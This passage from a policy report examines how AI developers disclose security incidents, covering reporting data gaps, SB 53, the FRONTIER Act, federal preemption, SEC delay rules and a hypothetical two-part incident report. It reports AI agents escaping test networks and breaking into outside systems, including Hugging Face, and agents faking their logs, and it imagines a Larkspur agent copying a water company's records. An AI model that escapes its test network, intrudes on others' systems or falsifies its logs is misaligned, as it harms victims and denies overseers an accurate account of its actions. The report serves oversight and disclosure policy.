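The table's eight rows from three developers are too few to rank the companies. Only four rows have reasonably complete dates, and two of those are Anthropic's October cases, which came from the same review. Anthropic has the most rows partly because it searched for incidents and published what it found. Google may have had fewer incidents, searched less or disclosed less, and the table doesn't show which.

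The way these cases became public also skews the average delay. Some made headlines because the notice was late, as in Australia and Philadelphia, so prompt and uneventful notices may be missing, which would make the average too high. Undiscovered incidents are missing too, and their delays are still growing, which makes the average too low. There is no way to tell which effect is larger.

The table's biggest omission is incidents that stayed within a developer's network. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, argues that companies feel more pressure to disclose harm to outsiders and can keep internal incidents hidden, so the public may see only "the tip of the iceberg", according to *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank CNAS. An OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had been happening internally for some time. In a lawsuit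 against OpenAI, Florida's attorney general alleges that developers were looking into tens of thousands of cases of agents bypassing guardrails, escaping test environments or behaving in similar ways. Many of the alleged cases may be trivial, but even a small fraction of them would greatly outnumber the rows in the table.

Better data already exists. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations, so it must have a list of when it found each incident and when it sent each notice. CAISI could ask for that list, with the victims' names removed, and ask Anthropic and Google for the same.

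## Public disclosure and security secrecy

Even if OpenAI gave CAISI its list of more than 100 notices, the public might never see it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and the results of their risk assessments. But they report incidents to the government privately, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation notes in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. Security agencies generally prefer private reporting because companies tell them more and intruders learn less.

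The Super Intelligence Force has asked for both openness and confidentiality. In October it told companies to "immediately disclose" incidents, without limiting the audience to the government. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* relays an Axios report that the Force called this a national security duty. In a television interview that month, Clayton spoke of what "the American people want to know" about oversight of AI. According to MeriTalk, he also asked for a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue between companies and government. Companies are rarely candid when competitors and victims' lawyers can see what they disclose.

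### The case for publicity

Arnold and Llerena argue that outsiders find things that companies and officials miss. In the days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, academics, sceptics and employees of rival developers examined the public facts. The researcher Stephen Casper asked how hard the test network was to escape, whether the instructions had put pressure on the agents, which safeguards were missing and how much effort it took to stop the agents. The answers help show whether the breach revealed a dangerous tendency or a badly built test. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, but nobody outside the companies can check that without a description of the engineering.

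The most important discovery depended on private access, which a defender of confidentiality could cite in support of secrecy. METR examined OpenAI's records and learned that the agents had faked their logs, which nobody could have learned from a blog post. But METR then published its findings, and readers could use them to judge OpenAI's own account.

Publicity also lets other companies protect themselves. Arnold and Llerena point out that a software flaw involved in one incident may affect many businesses, and they want the government to have the power to warn the vulnerable ones. For example, OpenAI's public admission prompted Anthropic to search its own tests, where it found three break-ins. Both companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, but Anthropic began the search only after the public statement. A private warning might have worked as well for Anthropic, but it would not have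 reached a small company with an exposed database and no membership in any sharing group.

The third argument concerns voters. Arnold and Llerena describe the growing gap between what developers and everyone else know as a problem of democratic governance as well as safety. More than half of voters in November's midterm elections told NBC's exit poll that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Those voters knew what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face, but they had little way of judging the government's response because no federal agency had explained what information it had received or when.

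Voters don't need the details immediately, and some supporters of public disclosure accept a delay. In October, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international registry of significant security incidents that would eventually become public, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The registry needs a set date for publication, because if it opened after five years it would mostly describe models that nobody used any more.

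Publishing a company's own account also doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. Americans for Responsible Innovation supports transparency but also wants independent verification. It quotes a warning from California's expert report on frontier AI that tobacco companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. Without verification, a misleading report can deceive more people if it is public than if it is confidential.

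### The case for secrecy

Some details are dangerous to publish. If an agent escapes through a software flaw and the developer describes that flaw before the software's maker has fixed it, criminals can use it too. Arnold and Llerena concede that worries about such information are real. Anthropic seems to have had a similar concern in October, when it published an account of several incidents without naming the affected systems, though it may also have wanted to spare their owners embarrassment.

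Most software flaws justify delaying public disclosure by weeks or months. A prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon can justify longer secrecy, since the same prompt may work on other developers' models. Even then, the developer can tell the public that its safeguards failed without publishing the prompt.

The Justice Department has a different reason for silence, since an announcement could lead a thief to move stolen weights off a server the FBI is watching. That reason lasts only until agents finish the investigation or lose the trail, and the company should still warn anyone who is in danger in the meantime.

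Developers and the legislators who wrote SB 53 want to protect trade secrets. Explaining an agent's behaviour may reveal to competitors how the company trains its models. Arnold and Llerena reply that clear confidentiality rules can protect that information. The date of a break-in, the number of victims and how long the company took to notice it are not trade secrets, even if investors would not welcome their disclosure.

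The best argument for secrecy is that companies will tell the government less without it. Hoefer explains that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. The Frontier Model Forum shares this concern. The Force did little to reassure companies when it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan quotes.

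Arnold and Llerena see a related unfairness in voluntary disclosure, which brings more scrutiny to open companies than to uncooperative ones. They propose making reporting mandatory and setting minimum contents for reports, so that a company gains nothing by looking less hard for problems. This meets much of the objection, but a company can still write as little as the law allows, so temporary confidentiality for the explanation of an incident seems worthwhile. Temporary confidentiality is much harder to defend for the fact that the incident happened.

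### Redactions, forwarding and yearly summaries

Public disclosure and security secrecy conflict in the documents that SB 53 requires developers to publish. A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law does not require anyone in government to approve the redactions or see the redacted text.

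This leaves a company's staff to decide what national security requires, possibly without a clearance or any contact at the NSA. They could withhold an embarrassing test result, by mistake or on purpose. They could also publish a model's hacking ability that the NSA would have preferred to keep secret. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would partly address this. A developer that redacted a publication would have to send the complete version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could set standards for justifying redactions. The developer's outside auditor would also see the complete version.

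California's public-records exemption doesn't protect copies of incident reports once they reach Washington. State officials who take a developer's confidentiality seriously therefore have a reason not to forward its reports. As a result, an exemption meant to keep reports from the public can also keep them from the FBI and other security agencies.

Yearly summaries have the opposite weakness. They are public, but there are so few developers that removing their names hides little. If Cal OES reported one case of a model deceiving its developer in 2026, most readers would guess OpenAI, and if it left the case out, they would not learn of it. Arnold and Llerena favour anonymous, aggregated reports because companies aren't punished for finding problems, but this works far better with thousands of reports than with one or two.

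The FRONTIER Act would also require a yearly anonymized summary, starting by 1 January 2028. Its definition of an incident covers any theft of weights or loss of control, even if nobody is hurt, so there would probably be more cases, making individual companies harder to identify. Until then, Cal OES could combine several years of incidents. It could also publish the number of reports it forwarded, how long it took, and similar facts about its own work. These would show whether the system is working without identifying any developer.

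### Employees who report to outside bodies

An employee can report what a company has chosen not to disclose, but protection from retaliation depends on the employee and what they report. According to the Institute for Law & AI, any employee of a frontier developer is protected when telling the authorities about a suspected violation of SB 53, such as a missing incident report or a misleading public statement. Only covered employees are protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. California's Attorney General runs a hotline and refers calls to the appropriate authority.

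Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to any employee who uses it and quarterly updates to the board. The institute identified a risk for these employees, who need only good faith to use the channel but need "reasonable cause" to win a retaliation claim if the company discovers who complained.

None of these provisions protects an employee who goes to a newspaper, and neither does the immunity in federal trade-secret law. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who reported a dangerous but lawful experiment might therefore be protected from retaliation under California law but lack the federal immunity.

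It makes sense to direct employees to officials first, because officials can check a claim before a false or dangerous detail spreads. But an employee whose report goes unanswered has no protected next step. Legislators could protect employees who then make a public statement if the agency hasn't replied within, for example, 60 days and the statement leaves out trade secrets and technical detail.

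### The federal effort to override state laws

The Trump administration has tried for a year to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

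The clearest effect on incident reporting so far came from a White House objection to a state bill, without a court ruling or a statute. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. In February 2026, the White House told the state's Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

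Rep. Obernolte's office, in its publicity for the FRONTIER Act, gives the usual reason for federal preemption, or overriding state law, which is to prevent a patchwork of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued for a "harmonized national approach" at a debate on 1 December and warned that conflicting rules cost small businesses most. His association estimates that preemption would save the government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate covers every kind of state AI law and depends on the association's assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI. It is almost no help in judging incident-reporting rules, which three states impose on a handful of very large companies under nearly identical definitions.

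At the same debate, Fiefia accepted that catastrophic risks crossing state lines are a federal matter but objected to a three-year ban on state action, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. His group also argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), acting alone, can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

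No federal statute had overridden the three states' reporting laws by early December 2026. The table sets out the main attempts.

| Route | Effect on state incident reporting | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department lawsuits | A court could strike down a state's law and put nothing in its place | The department sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state rewrote the law before any court ruled |
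| FTC policy statement | Would treat state laws as void where they conflict with a federal scheme | Proposed in July |
| Three-year freeze in a House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act | Could block state AI laws for three years | Still a draft in June, when 203 state lawmakers wrote against it |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Would replace state duties with reports to the Commerce Department | LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows only its referral to committee in July; it expires with this Congress on 3 January 2027 |
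| Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act | Would replace only weaker state laws | Outline released on 19 November, without full text; Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes |

Democrats won both chambers in November, so Trahan's version deserves the most attention. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte and that her version would also expand incident reporting.

### What would happen to state reporting

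If the Justice Department persuaded a court to strike down SB 53, developers would have no duty to report to Cal OES, and no federal reporting duty would take its place. The FTC's theory is harder to apply, because there is no federal AI reporting scheme for a state reporting law to conflict with.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would do more for security agencies than the state laws it would replace. A developer would have 72 hours to tell Commerce about stolen weights, even if the theft had injured no one. It would have 24 hours to report an imminent danger to life to a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction, rather than to the vaguer "authority" in the state laws. Commerce would also receive the summaries of risks from internal use, which it isn't clear California can forward. Penalties could reach $1 million for each day of a violation. But the section on reporting doesn't require Commerce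 to pass anything to the FBI, the NSA or CISA, and it limits access to staff with a specific need to know. Congress should amend the section to name those agencies.

States would no longer collect their own incident reports, but a state attorney general who opted in would receive the reports sent to Commerce and could sue a developer that failed to report. This would reverse the current arrangement, in which the federal government depends on the states. California would have no reports to cover in its yearly summary, and the public would have to wait for the federal summary.

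Commerce would have 180 days to set up its reporting channel. If the state duties ended on the day the bill became law, developers might have no one to report to for six months.

It is also unclear whether the bill would preempt SB 53. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in incident reporting, and California could argue that a law already in force isn't new. But the July *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws the clause targets, along with those of New York and Illinois. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws, so California's nuisance and unfair competition suit against OpenAI could probably continue. Such lawsuits can make internal records public.

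Trahan's newer version would let a state law stand if it is more protective, but this may preserve less state incident reporting than it appears to. In most categories, all three state laws cover only incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The federal bill doesn't have that requirement, so the states' reporting rules are weaker. States would have to strengthen their definitions to keep their reports, and someone would have to decide whether the changes were enough.

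### Delaying a public notice

The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) four-day rule for publicly disclosing cyber incidents already has a security exception. A listed company can delay disclosure for up to 30 days if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the commission so in writing. A serious incident alone does not qualify, because the risk must come from the disclosure. The Attorney General can extend the delay by up to 30 more days and then, in extraordinary cases involving national security, by up to 60 more. Companies request the delay through the FBI, either directly or with another agency's help.

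Neither the commission nor the Justice Department appears to publish a count of these delays, but at least two companies have revealed theirs:

- AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays on 9 May and 5 June, and the company told the public on 12 July, 84 days after it found out. By then, the authorities had caught at least one suspect.
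- F5, whose equipment manages network traffic for many large organizations, discovered in August 2025 that a state-backed hacker had stolen source code and details of flaws it hadn't yet fixed. The department approved a delay on 12 September. F5 announced the theft on 15 October, after 67 days, together with software fixes, and CISA ordered federal agencies to install them.

F5's case is close to a theft of model weights. The delay meant that customers received the warning and the fixes together, but they had spent two months running equipment whose weaknesses a foreign government might know, without being able to take extra precautions. The rule's critics think the exception is too narrow. Banking groups asked the commission in 2025 to drop the disclosure requirement, partly because they found the delay process too complicated. Criminals have noticed the rule too. In November 2023, shortly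 before it took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the commission that one of its own victims hadn't disclosed the attack.

For AI, the rule covers too few companies and incidents. It applies to listed companies, including Google's parent company and Meta. It could soon apply to Anthropic, which filed for a stock market listing in October, according to a photo caption in Hoefer's article. But the rule covers harm to a company's own systems and data, so a developer whose agent broke into someone else's database might have nothing to disclose. Its procedure for delaying disclosure is worth copying because a named official must justify each delay in writing and renew it before it runs out.

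### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers have a similar private arrangement. A researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker, allows a fixed time for a fix, and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero team allows 90 days, and withholds the technical details for another 30 if the maker meets the deadline.

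The deadline gives the software maker a reason to hurry. Google's Project Zero reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Other pressures probably contributed, and Google's researchers have more influence over a software maker than most people who find a flaw. In July 2025, the team also began to announce its reports within about a week of sending them, naming the product and the deadline but not describing the flaw.

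This method works well when an agent escapes through a bug in someone else's software. OpenAI took the first step, private notice, when it told JFrog about the flaw its agents had exploited. The method works poorly for the agent's own behaviour, because developers can't simply patch a tendency to ignore limits, and a fixed deadline might pass before anyone understood the cause. A jailbreak that works on five companies' models is an intermediate case. All five companies need private notice, and the researcher needs to know whom to contact at each.

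### Reports in two parts

A report can be split into a public part and a confidential annex, as US nuclear regulators have done for years. Since 2005, the law has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report to Congress every year, in classified and unclassified form, on the mock attacks it stages to test the guards at nuclear plants. The public learns how the guards performed overall without attackers learning which plant did badly. Concealing which site or company a result refers to is easier with dozens of plants than with five AI developers.

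The public part can also include too little evidence to convince skeptics. In January 2017, US intelligence agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. It had the same conclusions as the classified version but left out much of the evidence, so people who distrusted the agencies had little reason to change their minds. September's advisory on distillation had the same problem.

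Under the FRONTIER Act, if the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, notices to Congress would have to be unclassified as far as practicable, with a classified annex if necessary. The bill has no such format for incident reports, which would stay confidential.

### One incident in two parts

On 2 March 2027, an unreleased agent at a hypothetical developer called Larkspur finds a previously unknown flaw in a popular file-transfer program during a hacking exercise. The agent leaves the test network and copies 4,000 customer records from a water company. Larkspur discovers this on 8 March, shuts down the agent and phones the water company the same day. By 11 March it has filed a report with a public part and an annex.

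| Fact | Who receives it first | When the public receives it | Reason for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent broke into a company on 2 March, and Larkspur has shut it down | Water company, then CISA, the FBI, CAISI and the NSA | 11 March | Time for the victim to close the way in |
| When Larkspur noticed and whom it told | The same agencies | 11 March | None |
| The water company's name | The same agencies | When the company announces it or notifies its customers | The victim should speak first |
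| The flaw in the file-transfer program | The program's maker and CISA | When a fix is ready, or on 6 June at the latest | Other intruders could use it |
| Traces that the agent left | Water company and CISA, which warns other possible victims | With the flaw | They could point to the flaw |
| The agent's instructions and reasoning | CAISI and the NSA | A summary on 8 May; the transcript stays in the annex | The transcript could help people defeat other test controls |
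| How Larkspur trained the agent | CAISI | No fixed date; CAISI reviews it every year | Trade secrets |
| The customers' records | Water company | Never | Privacy |

The public part would also list each item in the annex, with the reason it was withheld and its release date, so readers would know that a flaw existed but not where. Larkspur would most like to move the second row into the annex. The company took six days to notice the incident, which is embarrassing but would not help an attacker. The water company would have its own notification duties, since all 50 states have laws on notifying people whose personal data a breach exposes, according to CNA.

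Some dates could change. If criminals began using the flaw on 20 April, CISA should publish a warning that day, because secrecy would then protect only the criminals. If the program's maker hadn't produced a fix by 6 June, Larkspur would publish anyway and describe how to switch off the vulnerable feature. If a foreign service had stolen Larkspur's weights instead, the FBI might want to delay the first notice. Larkspur should need a written decision from the Attorney General for each 30-day delay, as listed companies do now.

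Larkspur has an incentive to put too much in the annex. CAISI would hold both parts and could tell the company to move a fact from the annex to the public part. No law gives CAISI that power, but Larkspur could grant it in the agreement under which CAISI already tests its models.
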